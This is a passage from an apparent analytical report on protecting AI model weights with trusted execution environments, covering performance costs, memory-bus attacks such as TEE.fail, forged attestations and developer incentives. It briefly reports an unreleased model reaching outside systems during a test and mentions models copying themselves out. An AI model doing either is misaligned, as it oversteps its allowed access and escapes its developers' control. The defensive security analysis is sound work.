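| 1 hour | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| 1 day | 0.01% | 0.04% |

These figures assume that the eight links work in parallel and that nothing else slows loading. In practice, the machine must also read the model from storage and remove the owner's encryption. Asad and Grunseid found that one CPU core can handle at most 13.9 GB per second of a common type of encryption, so a single core would need at least 72 seconds for 1 TB. Storage that delivers 10 GB per second would need 100 seconds to read the same amount, with or without protection. If the machine reads from slow storage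 and loads the model at the same time, the extra delay on the links adds nothing to the total time.

Slow loading is therefore a minor problem for a service that updates its model weekly and runs it all day, but a serious one for a company that offers many rarely used models on a few GPUs or starts extra servers during short bursts of traffic. Such a company can keep several small models in GPU memory. A B200 could hold ten 16 GB models and still have about 23 GB for requests. If the models are variants of one base model, the company can load the base once and swap only the LoRA add-ons. An 84 MB add-on takes about 24 milliseconds to load even at 3.5 GB per second.

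### Tuning and repairing software without the usual tools

Engineers normally speed up a model by recording how long each GPU kernel takes and rewriting the slow ones. In protected mode, Nvidia's profiler, Nsight Systems, still starts but records no GPU activity, and the usual GPU timer is unreliable. Asad and Grunseid advise relying on CPU and total throughput measurements instead.

Most kernel tuning doesn't need the real weights. The time for a matrix multiplication depends mainly on the size of the matrices and the number format, so engineers can tune on an unprotected GPU with random weights. Mixture-of-experts models are a partial exception, because the weights determine which expert processes each token. The owner could export only the number of tokens each expert receives and reproduce those counts in tests. Someone with access to the test machines could still learn the model's architecture,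 which Pattern Labs and Anthropic also want to keep secret.

Testing with random weights on an unprotected GPU doesn't reveal delays that the protection itself causes. To find those, Asad and Grunseid had to switch on the GPU's debugging mode. The key service must never release real keys to a machine in that mode, because anyone who can debug the program can probably copy the weights.

Faults in the live service are harder to investigate. Engineers would normally log in to the affected machine, look at its memory and try a few commands. Meta has disabled such access to its production machines. In its place, Meta provides three limited sources of information:

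- Logs leave the virtual machine only if they match a list of approved message patterns, and the list is part of the measurement.
- Counters report figures such as total memory use, GPU temperature and power draw.
- A diagnostic program carries out a small set of approved commands, some of them only at a limited rate. Its crash reports omit data that might have come from users.

An owner of weights would have to change this design to protect them. Meta doesn't restrict the logs that leave the virtual machine while it is starting, because no user has sent a message yet. The machine appears to load its models then, so a crash report could contain weights. A system that protects weights should filter its logs from the moment it receives the decryption key.

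For weights, a strict limit on the total volume of data leaving the hardware protects better than trying to recognise every dangerous message. An attacker who could send 1 MB per second through a diagnostic channel would extract 1 TB in less than 12 days, while extracting the same amount at 1 KB per second would take about 32 years.

These tools help only with problems that the designers foresaw. When engineers need other information, they have to add a new log message or command and release it like any other change. Suppose that to find a fault, an engineer has to answer ten questions, each depending on the previous answer. That might take an afternoon with a login, but it takes two weeks with one approved release a day. Engineers can reproduce many faults on test machines with random weights, but some occur only with the real model or on one server.

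For those cases, the owner could approve in advance a version of the software with more detailed logs, and have the key service accept it only on a few isolated machines during an emergency. This shortens the delay but weakens the protection on those machines. An attacker inside the company might then try to create an emergency to get this version accepted.

### Fine-tuning inside the boundary

Staff can fine-tune a model without seeing the weights they are changing. The owner could approve a training program that takes examples and a few numerical settings, trains the model inside the TEE and encrypts the new weights there. Staff would see only test scores and summaries of the training run.

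This works well for a company that repeats the same procedure with new data. A research team that invents training methods would need to change the program many times a day, and each change would go through review. The settings also need strict checks. For example, an option that sets where the program saves its progress could cause it to write readable weights to an ordinary disk.

A team can develop a new method on an unprotected small or public model, then submit the finished program for approval and run it on the protected model. This approach exposes nothing valuable during development. But a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and the team would have to find the cause using the same restricted logs.

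### Research that needs to see inside

Interpretability researchers study how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour. They often record activations, change some and observe the effect. Many also examine the weights directly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention this research as a possible use of TEEs but leave it out of their design.

Allowing researchers to see activations and not weights gives surprisingly little protection. Suppose a layer multiplies its input X by a weight matrix W to produce the output Y. If a researcher records both X and Y for enough tokens, ordinary algebra gives

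W = X⁻¹Y

Recovering a matrix with 4,096 rows takes 4,096 tokens with linearly independent inputs, about as much text as a ten-page document. Rounding in the recorded values makes the result inexact, but more tokens reduce the error. By repeating this for every matrix, a thief could rebuild nearly the whole model from data that looks harmless.

Even without such exact pairs, activations are a very large channel out of the TEE. Recording the 4,096 activations that leave each of the 32 layers of Llama 3 8B produces 262 KB per token, more than 100,000 times the roughly 17 bits needed to identify the chosen token.

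A safer approach is an interface for approved queries. The researcher chooses a prompt, a layer and a type of measurement, and a program inside the TEE returns a short result, such as how strongly the activations match a given pattern. If each query returns at most 100 numbers of 2 bytes each, a thief would need 80 million queries to extract as much data as the 16 GB of weights contain. A useful copy might need less, so the owner should also limit the number of queries per person and watch for unusual sequences of queries.

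Such an interface suits research with settled methods, such as checking each new version of a model for known warning signs. It is much less suited to exploratory work, because researchers often don't know in advance what they want to measure, and every new type of measurement requires new code next to the weights. The owner could offer a small set of operations that researchers combine freely, so they wouldn't need a new release for each idea. Each added operation makes the interface more useful but also makes it harder to predict what somebody could extract.

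Many developers would probably prefer to keep a separate, readable copy for research. Researchers can then use any tool or method, but a thief can attack that copy instead of the protected servers. Keeping it on an isolated network, as RAND proposes for such work, makes theft over the internet much harder. It protects less against theft by the researchers themselves, or by someone who has bribed or threatened one of them. Protecting the production servers is therefore more useful when fewer people have access to the research copy.

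The owner could give most researchers a smaller or older model and reserve the newest for a few. A thief who stole the widely shared model would then get something less valuable. But most researchers may miss behaviour that appears only in the newest model, and this is often the behaviour they most want to understand.

The strictest designs allow no readable copy of the weights. For models that need SL4 or SL5, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that even the owner might have no direct access to them. The owner could train the model on well-guarded ordinary machines, then encrypt it and destroy every readable copy, or carry out the whole training inside a TEE. With the first option, researchers can study the model freely only until the readable copies are destroyed. With the second, they never can, and code changes have to be reviewed during training, when developers make them most often.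 In both cases, researchers can apply a method invented later only by getting a new program approved.

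## What the protection leaves exposed, and what more would cost

Even a deployment with no readable copy of the weights has weaknesses. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker who controls everything outside the TEE, including the operating system, network and storage that holds the encrypted weights. A TEE that works as designed keeps the weights secret from that attacker, whether a curious administrator or an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group they quote, aims only for such an attack not to be "economically or logically viable".

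### Attacks that leave the hardware intact

The approved software has to read the weights, so a bug in it can expose them, and attestation doesn't reveal such bugs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list the Linux kernel, network clients, code that parses incoming data, and libraries such as PyTorch as possible weak points. For SL5, RAND recommends a permanent team that searches for unknown flaws in these components. Ten specialists at $400,000 each would cost $4 million a year, however many GPUs they protect. A large developer could easily afford this, but a company with a few servers could not.

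Side channels are harder to find by reading code. Gloria Z cites Spectre and Foreshadow, which exploited the way processors work ahead to save time, and Plundervolt, which caused calculation errors by changing a processor's voltage. Chip makers can patch many such flaws, but researchers keep finding new ones, including two attacks on Intel TDX in 2024 called Heckler and TDXdown. Some fixes also slow the chip down, because the behaviour that leaks secrets also makes it faster. Renting whole machines keeps other customers' programs off the same chip. This costs nothing extra for a large model that fills its servers anyway, but it doesn't stop an attacker who already controls the host.

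A thief can also copy the encrypted weights and wait until the key leaks or somebody breaks the encryption. The owner can't change the key on a stolen copy. Most models lose value as newer ones replace them, but a model with dangerous abilities may still be dangerous years later, so encrypted files need access controls too.

No TEE stops users from training another model on the protected model's answers. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a model costs half a cent per thousand tokens, so a billion tokens of answers cost about $5,000 to produce. Customers pay more than that, but far less than the reported $78 million in computing for GPT-4. The copy will usually be worse than the original. Owners can limit how much each account may ask and watch for suspicious patterns, but if the TEE also hides prompts from the operator, this monitoring has to run inside it. Gloria Z suggests classifiers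 that pass flagged requests to a second protected system, which would add more code for reviewers to check.

### Why servers dropped the strongest memory checks

Encryption hides data in memory but doesn't reveal whether somebody has changed it. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a technical primer, describes a replay attack, in which a hypervisor saves old ciphertext and later puts it back. The virtual machine decrypts the old data without an error and uses it. AMD's first two versions of SEV had no defence against this attack. SEV-SNP controls which software may change each page of memory, which stops the hypervisor but not someone who tampers with the memory hardware.

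To detect altered data, a processor can store a short cryptographic tag with each block of memory. *SecDDR* (Fakhrzadehgan, Ramrakhyani and colleagues, 2022) describes 8-byte tags on 64-byte blocks, which add 12.5 percent to memory use. But an attacker can replay old data with its matching tag. To prevent this, early versions of Intel SGX also counted the changes to each block and protected the counters with a tree of checks. The top of the tree stayed on the processor chip, where an attacker could not alter it. Checking one block could require a memory read at each level below.

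This was practical in early SGX because it protected so little memory. *Security, Performance and Energy Trade-offs of Hardware-assisted Memory Protection Mechanisms* (2019) puts the protected memory at 128 MB, of which programs could use 93.5 MB. The paper cites acceptable slowdowns for programs that read memory in order, but slowdowns of up to ten times for random access.

Intel's engineers explain why this didn't suit large servers. According to Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, which Intel first published in 2021, each extra level of the tree multiplies the protected memory by eight. One terabyte is 8,192 times as much as 128 MB, and since

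8⁴ = 4,096 < 8,192 < 8⁵ = 32,768

the tree would need five more levels. Intel removed the tree instead, which left only a small encryption delay on each memory access.

| | Early SGX | Server SGX |
|---|---|---|
| Protected memory | 128 MB | 512 GB to 1 TB |
| Stops software from reading, altering or replaying memory | Yes | Yes |
| Stops physical attackers from reading memory | Yes | Only if they see each ciphertext once |
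| Stops physical attackers from altering or replaying memory | Yes | No |

The survey *TEE-based Key-Value Stores* (2025) lists up to 512 GB of protected memory for server SGX, while other researchers list 1 TB, perhaps because they count two processors. Intel keeps out malicious software without the integrity tree by marking each block that protected software has written and checking at start-up that no two protected addresses share the same memory.

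Johnson and colleagues acknowledged that the new encryption protects against someone who sees the ciphertext once, but not against someone who watches it while the data changes. Weights stay the same while a model runs, so this limit matters less for them than for other data in memory, such as the keys that sign attestations.

### The memory-bus attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that use this weakness: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. All three involve equipment attached to the connection between a server's processor and its memory. SecurityWeek reports that WireTap and Battering RAM worked only with older DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail works with the DDR5 memory in current servers.

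The TEE.fail attack requires physical access and control of the server's operating system. The equipment cost less than $1,000 second-hand, according to Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) in *TEE.fail*, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for such a setup. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, gives about 15 minutes for TEE.fail and under 45 for WireTap, while Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, calls TEE.fail a three-minute attack. A maintenance visit would be long enough by any of these estimates. The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research.

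The damage differed by manufacturer:

- **Intel.** Chuang and colleagues extracted the key that certifies a processor's attestations from a machine that Intel rated as fully up to date. They could then sign false attestations for any software under SGX or TDX.
- **AMD.** They extracted a signing key from a program inside a SEV-SNP virtual machine. AMD's latest processors hide ciphertext from the hypervisor, but this didn't help against someone with access to the hardware.
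- **Nvidia.** They did not need to break the GPU's own encryption. With a forged Intel attestation, they presented the attestation of a protected GPU in another computer as their own, and ran AI software without any TEE while passing Nvidia's checks.

A GPU attestation shows that a genuine GPU is in protected mode somewhere. Only the CPU's attestation can show that the approved software controls that GPU, so GPU attestation is no stronger than the CPU's.

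For an owner of weights, the forged attestations are more serious than the loss of one server. If the key service accepts any genuine Intel processor, a thief could forge attestations with a key extracted from a processor they bought themselves, without entering the owner's data centre. They would still need the encrypted weights and a connection to the key service. If the service accepts only listed processors, the thief would have to attack one of those.

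Neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix the problem. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel took the same position and told the researchers that it can't change the memory encryption through a microcode update. A server bought in 2025 and used for five years will therefore have this weakness until 2030. Nvidia's confidential computing relies on Intel's and AMD's confidential virtual machines, as SecurityWeek notes, so better GPUs alone wouldn't remove the weakness.

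By 2026, the main response was to check where a processor is, without repairing the memory encryption. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects now verify that a machine is in a secure data centre, or accept only specific processors. Intel has also published a standard, Platform Ownership Endorsement, that lets an operator sign a statement that it controls a particular processor. A factory reset gives the processor a new identity and invalidates the old statement. The Ritual engineer writes that Intel hadn't yet shipped the tools for these statements and that AMD had announced nothing similar.

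### The chip maker's own keys

Someone with the chip maker's keys could forge attestations without touching a server. Johnson and colleagues confirm that Intel stores a copy of the root key from which each processor derives its attestation identity. Servers with several processors generate their own shared root key, but Intel's registration service receives a copy of that too. Intel needs these copies to issue certificates. A thief inside Intel, or a government that could compel the company, might use the copies to produce valid attestations for software that never ran.

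A list of accepted processors gives little protection here, because the forger could imitate one on the list. Keeping the key service on a private network and requiring a signature from the operator as well helps more. Requiring Nvidia's signature adds less, since TEE.fail showed an attacker can borrow a genuine GPU attestation from elsewhere.

The Ritual engineer worries most that a government might order the cloud company to hand over data and the chip maker to hand over keys, without the customer finding out. The essay's example is the national security letter, a secret demand for records. American authorities issued more than 11,000 of these letters in 2023, but they are a poor example because they cover only limited records such as subscriber details. Other legal powers may reach further, and a foreign owner who relies on American clouds and chips has more reason to worry about them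 than an American owner.

Owners also can't easily check whether the chips contain mistakes or deliberate weaknesses. When Census Labs tested confidential virtual machines with Intel processors and H100s on Google's cloud, attestation worked as expected, but the researchers could not independently verify the firmware it depends on. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that someone could tamper with hardware before it reaches the data centre.

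### Exposure in the three deployments

An owner's guarded data centre offers the best protection against physical attacks. Few people can touch the servers, the owner knows who they are, and the key service can list every processor. Locked cages, cameras and a rule that nobody works on a server alone make a 15-minute attack much harder to hide, though an insider could still bribe or deceive a colleague. If technicians open servers 1,000 times a year for two hours each, having a second person present adds 2,000 hours of work, or about one full-time job.

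Large clouds have similar defences. The Ritual engineer describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control at Google's data centres. But the owner of the weights has to trust the cloud company to maintain these defences, and also needs proof that its software is running in that company's data centres. Microsoft and Amazon include their own signatures in their attestations. In early 2026, Google didn't do this for its ordinary confidential virtual machines, so an attestation from a machine in its data centre looked the same as one from a machine in someone's basement. Google was reportedly working on a fix.

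An owner can't assume that a customer's premises have any of these defences. The 2025 attacks contradict a custody company's claim, repeated in RAND's short guide to confidential computing, that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". A TEE still prevents casual copying, which may be enough for a modestly valuable model under a contract but isn't enough for a model whose theft would be a disaster.

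The number of sites matters too, because one theft is enough. If each site has an independent chance q of a successful theft in a year, the chance of at least one theft across n sites is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If the risk at each site is 1 percent, the combined risk is 5 percent for five data centres and 87 percent for 200 customer sites.

### Prices for stronger hardware

Restoring full memory checks would slow the system somewhat. In tests by Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues, their SecDDR design was on average 18.8 percent faster than a modern version of the tree and within 1 percent of memory with encryption but no replay protection. The tree therefore reduced performance by about 16 percent on average, and making up for that would require about 19 percent more hardware. On the worst program, SecDDR was nearly three times as fast as the tree.

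SecDDR avoids the tree by encrypting the tags differently each time they travel between processor and memory, so an old tag no longer works. It needs extra circuits in some of the memory chips, so memory manufacturers would have to cooperate with Intel or AMD. *SecScale* (Sunny, Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2024) proposes another design, in which the processor uses data before it has finished checking it, and reports a 10 percent advantage over the nearest alternative. Both designs are research proposals, so an owner can't yet buy this protection.

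These results come from CPUs. GPU memory is harder to tap because it sits in the same package as the GPU, and Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues regard attacks inside a package as much more difficult. If a GPU maker added an 8-byte tag to every 64-byte block, decode would read 12.5 percent more data. Since decode speed depends mostly on memory reads, throughput could fall by about 11 percent. A designer could probably reduce this loss by tagging larger blocks of weights, since the GPU reads weights in long runs and never changes them while serving.

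A tamper-resistant enclosure would protect the whole server, including the links between chips. The specialised device that RAND wants for SL5 would be the strictest version, but there seems to be no published price for one large enough for a modern AI server. One obstacle is removing heat without leaving openings through which someone could reach the electronics. Asad and Grunseid measured 687 watts per busy B200, so eight give off about 5.5 kilowatts. Repairs would also be more expensive, because opening the enclosure should erase the keys, and staff would have to check the server again before it received new ones.

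Auditable chips are meant to reduce the need to trust the manufacturer. Gloria Z points to OpenTitan and Caliptra, open designs for the small security components that check firmware and hold keys. Some open designs are already in commercial products such as Chromebooks. Outsiders can inspect part of the design, but they can't confirm that the factory followed it. The Trustless TEE Initiative wants to build open chips that generate their keys from tiny physical variations in the silicon, so that the manufacturer never has a copy. The Ritual engineer expects this research to take years and cost millions of dollars, with four years for the key component alone. A large AI developer could easily afford that, but the chips wouldn't be ready in time to protect a model released next year.

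### Whether TEEs are worth using against states

Gloria Z judges current TEEs "unacceptably vulnerable" for verifying an international AI treaty, where the country under inspection owns the chips, can open them at any time and may influence their manufacturer. She thinks the many flaws can be fixed and that the chip makers' control of the keys is the hardest problem. A developer that guards its own building is safer, because a foreign state first has to get someone inside. But intelligence agencies recruit insiders, and a TEE that fails after 15 minutes of access can't be the main defence against them.

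Dionna Glaze, who worked on firmware transparency at Google, defends a more limited purpose for confidential computing. The Ritual engineer quotes her as rejecting the idea that a TEE can remove the host from the trust boundary altogether, since "no security layer has ever been bulletproof". She thinks its aim should be to make it too expensive to force a cloud company to reveal customers' data. A reader of the essay objected that this amounts to trusting Google, Microsoft or Amazon. The engineer replied that the owner relies on these companies to guard the hardware, which current TEEs can't protect.

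A TEE still reduces the amount of trust required. A thief who controls a server over the network also needs a software flaw, an unpatched side channel or an accomplice in the building to steal the weights. Most attackers, including many who work for states, would much rather steal a model remotely than send someone into a guarded site.

How much protection a TEE adds depends on whether the other layers can fail independently of it. If a TEE stops nine out of ten attempted thefts and a limit on outgoing data stops nine out of ten of the rest, only one in a hundred succeeds. But if the data limit runs as software on the same server, one firmware flaw might defeat both. A separate network device with its own administrators is a better second layer, and its cost doesn't depend on how much the TEE slows the GPUs.

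## Whether model developers would accept the costs

No leading AI developer appears to have said publicly that it runs all its serving or all its training in TEEs. Developers have mostly used TEEs to hide customers' prompts, a feature that customers request and may pay for. Protecting the weights mainly benefits the developer and the public, so the developer has to pay for it.

### What developers have built so far

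Anthropic has published the most about protecting weights. In June 2025 it was building a version of its small trusted loader for its own servers. To the rest of the serving software, the loader looks like a "virtual accelerator". It runs only programs that several engineers have reviewed and a secure build server has signed. Anthropic described the work as early and said it was too soon to predict the outcome.

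OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) put trusted computing for accelerators first among the six security measures it called for. OpenAI wanted each GPU to have its own cryptographic identity, which would let an owner encrypt weights so that only a chosen group of GPUs could decrypt them. OpenAI also warned that the technology was young and that its success was "far from given".

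OpenAI has continued to ask for such hardware. Its hardware chief, Richard Ho, called for secure execution paths in CPUs and accelerators, along with kill switches for AI clusters, according to TechRadar's *The models are really devious*. OpenAI has also advertised for a *Hardware Platform Security Architect* to align new hardware with its "trusted computing and cryptographic requirements". For deployments in other countries, OpenAI promises protections that include "hardware-backed security", which could mean a TEE or a security chip that only stores keys.

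The TEE product OpenAI is testing protects prompts and answers. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a small group of business customers gained access in November 2026. OpenAI's engineers should be unable to read what these customers send. A companion system checks for misuse. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention*, it shows OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert unless the customer shares more.

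*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* notes that Apple, Google and Meta already run private clouds of this kind. Gloria Z adds that Google's design mentions protected TPUs. TPUs had no protected mode of their own in late 2025, so Google may mean that it isolates the machine containing them.

Google also offers the clearest commercial example of weight protection. In April 2025, Google and Nvidia announced that Gemini models would run on customers' premises, on Blackwell servers with confidential computing. They said this would protect both the customer's data and Google's model. Google has an obvious reason to want its model protected there, since the customer controls the building.

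| System | What it is meant to protect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's confidential inference | Weights and prompts | In development in June 2025 |
| Gemini on customers' premises | Weights and prompts | Announced in April 2025 |
| OpenAI's Private Inference | Prompts and answers | Early test in November 2026 |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute, Google's Private AI Compute, Meta's Private Processing | Users' data | In production |

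A developer with a working privacy product has already paid for the protected servers and most of the software changes. To protect the weights on those servers, it would still have to encrypt the stored model, run a key service and remove readable copies elsewhere. That is much less work than starting from nothing, so weight protection may reach many services through privacy products.

### The price for a billion-dollar fleet

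Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year on hardware for serving its models. A 3 percent throughput loss is realistic for adapted software generating long answers on several Blackwell GPUs. Asad and Grunseid measured a 39 percent loss with standard software on a busy B200. The table shows what the developer would have to spend to keep its output unchanged.

| Throughput loss | Extra hardware per year | With $12 million for staff | Cut in yearly theft risk needed to break even |
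|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $31 million | $43 million | 0.9 percentage points |
| 20% | $250 million | $262 million | 5.2 percentage points |
| 39% | $639 million | $651 million | 13 percentage points |

The staff figure assumes 30 people at $400,000 each, or $12 million. Twenty of them adapt the serving software, review releases and run the key service, and ten search for flaws. This cost hardly depends on the size of the fleet. A company with $10 million of serving hardware would need only $310,000 of extra hardware to make up for a 3 percent loss, but it would spend more on the team than on its entire fleet. It would do better to rent protected servers from a specialist.

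The last column assumes that a theft would cost the developer $5 billion. If protection costs C a year and a theft would cost L, protection pays for itself when it lowers the yearly probability of theft by at least C/L. For a 3 percent loss, that is $43 million/$5 billion, or 0.9 percentage points. Nobody knows the probability or cost of a theft well, but the calculation shows that whether protection is worth its cost depends heavily on the serving software. A developer might believe that TEEs lower its risk by one percentage point, but few would believe that they lower it by 13.

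The price of training is a poor guide to L, because the developer still has its model after a theft. If the developer lost only the $78 million that the computing to train GPT-4 reportedly cost, even the cheapest case in the table would have to cut the probability of theft by 55 percentage points to break even. The financial case for protection therefore depends on lost sales, a lost lead over competitors, and harm from misuse of the stolen model.

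Delays can cost more than hardware. If a new model would bring in an extra $2 billion a year, each week of delay would lose $38 million in revenue, more than the yearly cost of the extra hardware needed to make up for a 3 percent throughput loss. Delays to serving software cost much less. An update that makes the fleet 10 percent faster saves about $91 million a year, so a week's wait for approval costs $1.75 million. A developer should therefore care more about quick approval of new weights than of new serving software.

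### The case that developers will pay

With adapted software, the hardware cost is small enough to be an ordinary business decision. A developer might pay 3 percent for a better backup system or a second supplier. Several companies now need the same changes to vLLM and SGLang, so those changes may become standard, which would leave each developer with less work.

The cost of encryption and trusted hardware for a frontier service spread over many servers is still unknown, so a developer deciding today whether to adopt them would have to run its own tests.

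Customers are another source of money. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argues that stronger privacy will make frontier models useful for more kinds of work. Faisal says that customers such as hospitals, banks, law firms and government agencies have often been unable to send their data to an outside AI company. In September 2026, Cohere added confidential computing to Model Vault, a product that gives each customer separate servers. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) links the launch to recent public disputes over what data OpenAI and Anthropic saw and kept.

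The price increase for customers could be small, depending on how much throughput is lost. If hardware accounts for half the price of a service, a 3 percent throughput loss raises the price by about 1.5 percent, and a 39 percent loss raises it by about 32 percent. A bank might not notice a 1.5 percent increase, but many customers would switch providers over a 32 percent increase.

Evidence of demand is mixed. In a survey by the Confidential Computing Consortium and the market research firm IDC, reported by VentureBeat, 18 percent of organisations used confidential computing in production and 57 percent were running pilots. The survey covered confidential computing in general, and the consortium exists to promote it. Use for AI looks much smaller. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, estimates that TEE-based companies carry at most 0.5 percent of the roughly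 25 trillion tokens a day on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. OpenRouter's customers may care more about price than a hospital would, so the share is weak evidence about regulated industries.

Developers can also meet some of this demand without TEEs. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards store monitoring data in the customer's cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic doesn't charge for this, and customers pay only their cloud company for storage and traffic. A customer satisfied with that arrangement would give Anthropic no reason to move its models into TEEs.

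The remaining argument is that a theft would cost far more than protection. In her talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads the SL5 task force, stresses that a thief can remove a model's safety training and use the model for anything. She expects models that can replace human workers to be among the most valuable resources on earth. If she is right, even the 20 percent case in the table would cost little compared with a theft.

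The developer may not bear that loss, however. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argues in his early 2025 essay *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that a company could lose its weights without the public finding out, which would harm users and national security but not the company. A company that counts only its own losses will then spend too little on security. This seems the most serious weakness in the argument that developers will protect weights out of self-interest.

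### The case that they will refuse

A developer with plenty of money may still be unable to buy enough chips, in which case lost throughput means turning away customers. If each dollar of serving hardware brings in two dollars of revenue, a 3 percent loss of throughput on the $1 billion fleet costs $60 million in sales, and a 20 percent loss costs $400 million. OpenAI's test suggests that suitable capacity is limited, since the company is still adding protected servers before it widens access.

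The developer could protect only its most valuable model. If that model runs on a tenth of the developer's servers, a 20 percent loss of output on those servers reduces total output by 2 percent. This works for a restricted model with a few customers, but less well when the newest model is also the most popular, which is common.

Mixed fleets are harder to deal with, because no software update can give a chip a protected mode that its designers left out. OpenAI is adding another design, an inference chip called Jalapeño that it developed with Broadcom and planned to start deploying by the end of 2026. The number of sites is also growing. Mint's *OpenAI goes local in India, enables in-country GPT-6 Luna API inference* (2026) reports that OpenAI now processes some requests in India, Australia and Japan to meet customers' rules on where data may go.

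A developer that designs its own chips can ask for a protected mode, and Ho's remarks suggest that OpenAI wants one. The developer would have to wait for it, though. According to elsiejang1, Nvidia began researching GPU confidential computing around 2019 because a single customer asked for it, and first shipped it in July 2023. If the work took as long, a developer that added the requirement to a new chip in late 2026 might wait until about 2030, although Nvidia's published experience could shorten this.

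Slower research worries developers more than the price of hardware. Brundage argues that the main drawback of security is lost speed, and that no company could accept a measure that slowed its research or product development by half. Researchers might also leave for a competitor with fewer restrictions. Thiergart rejects the strict separation of information used in secret government programmes because it would make AI companies too unproductive.

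These objections are much weaker for serving. Customers never need to read the weights, and Brundage claims that nearly all uses within AI companies don't need direct access either. He is probably right about staff who test models, build products or run standard fine-tuning. Interpretability research and the development of new training methods are exceptions, and they matter a great deal to the companies that do this work. A developer can avoid most of these problems by protecting only its serving fleet.

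Competition makes every delay more damaging to a developer. When he wrote, Brundage thought no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in the main race to build language models. A company that tightened security when its competitors did not would risk losing its lead, so he expected companies to add measures gradually and to remain vulnerable to the most capable states.

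Anthropic's recent policy fits this prediction. In February 2026, it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages dangerous capabilities. The new version relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. A roadmap can still lead to strong security, but the company can postpone expensive measures when a competitor catches up.

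Companies could reduce this pressure by sharing the work. Brundage suggests that they publish their results and governments pay for some of the research. American developers have asked Congress for an antitrust exemption so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation (training a copy on a model's answers), according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. Testing protected GPUs together would be a sensible use of such an exemption, because every buyer of a given chip gets the same flaws.

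Developers have also accepted long delays when they saw an immediate danger. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened network access and permissions across its research systems after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a test. It also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports. Competition therefore doesn't rule out expensive safety measures, but OpenAI acted after an incident and for a limited time. A TEE slows every request for as long as the service runs, to prevent a theft that may never happen.

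Finally, a developer may question paying for hardware that a state can defeat by getting someone into the building. Even the SL5 task force had not settled how to serve models while protecting them from such attackers. Thiergart listed it as an open question whether a model could answer any outside requests at SL5.

Trusted execution environments (TEEs) and physical security stop different attacks. Brundage wants chips that resist direct access, but he would still have several people watch anyone who comes near them. TEEs give a developer that already pays for guards and staff checks added protection against theft over the network. Without those measures, TEEs would offer limited protection against states.

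### Cheaper measures that compete for the same effort

Security teams have limited time, and several other measures reduce the risk of theft without slowing the GPUs. Thiergart informally estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 or becoming solid at SL3, that a few may have begun on SL4, and that some were far behind. If the estimate was right, most developers had easier work to finish before the SL4 measures, which include confidential computing. The estimate rests on private conversations, so outsiders can't check it, and developers have probably made progress since.

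Limiting outgoing data can slow the theft of model weights because the weights are much larger than the answers a server normally sends. Suppose one server produces 10,000 tokens per second at about 4 bytes each, or 40 KB per second. An intruder who filled this entire channel with stolen data would need 289 days to extract 1 TB. If the intruder could use only a tenth of it without anyone noticing, the theft would take almost eight years. However, a hundred servers leaking different parts of the model at that lower rate could finish in a month, so the owner has to monitor all the servers together. Compressing the weights first would also shorten the theft.

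Brundage proposes installing software and hardware at both ends of each data-centre cable to let through only approved kinds of traffic, up to a daily limit. Anything else would trigger a careful review. Anthropic already limits outgoing bandwidth, and in 2025 it was considering a further limit on the servers that hold readable weights. Limiting outgoing traffic looks like the best protection for most developers to buy first, because it works with every kind of chip and also restricts a model that tries to copy itself out. It doesn't stop someone from physically removing the data.

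Developers can reduce the risk of theft by letting fewer people copy the weights. Suppose each person with this access has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance per year of copying the weights for a thief. The yearly risk is 9.5 percent with 1,000 such people and 0.5 percent with 50. This reduction of 9 percentage points would justify even the 20 percent throughput loss in the earlier table, but it requires no extra GPUs. The drawback is that the other 950 people lose time when they have to ask for something or work through an interface.

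In 2024, OpenAI described security controls for its research clusters that include role-based access, separated networks and a key management service, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*. These measures limit what employees and stolen accounts can access, but an intruder who takes over the hypervisor can bypass many of them.

Staff could query and fine-tune a model through a hardened interface, a small program that never returns the model's weights. Brundage notes that badly designed interfaces have let outsiders steal parts of models, but he considers this problem solvable. He would like governments and charities to fund well-documented open-source designs, with worked examples for GPUs, TPUs and Trainium chips. A small developer could then copy a tested design.

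A developer that later adopts TEEs will need all three measures anyway, so it makes sense to start with these measures. TEEs then add protection from people who control the server, such as a cloud company's staff.

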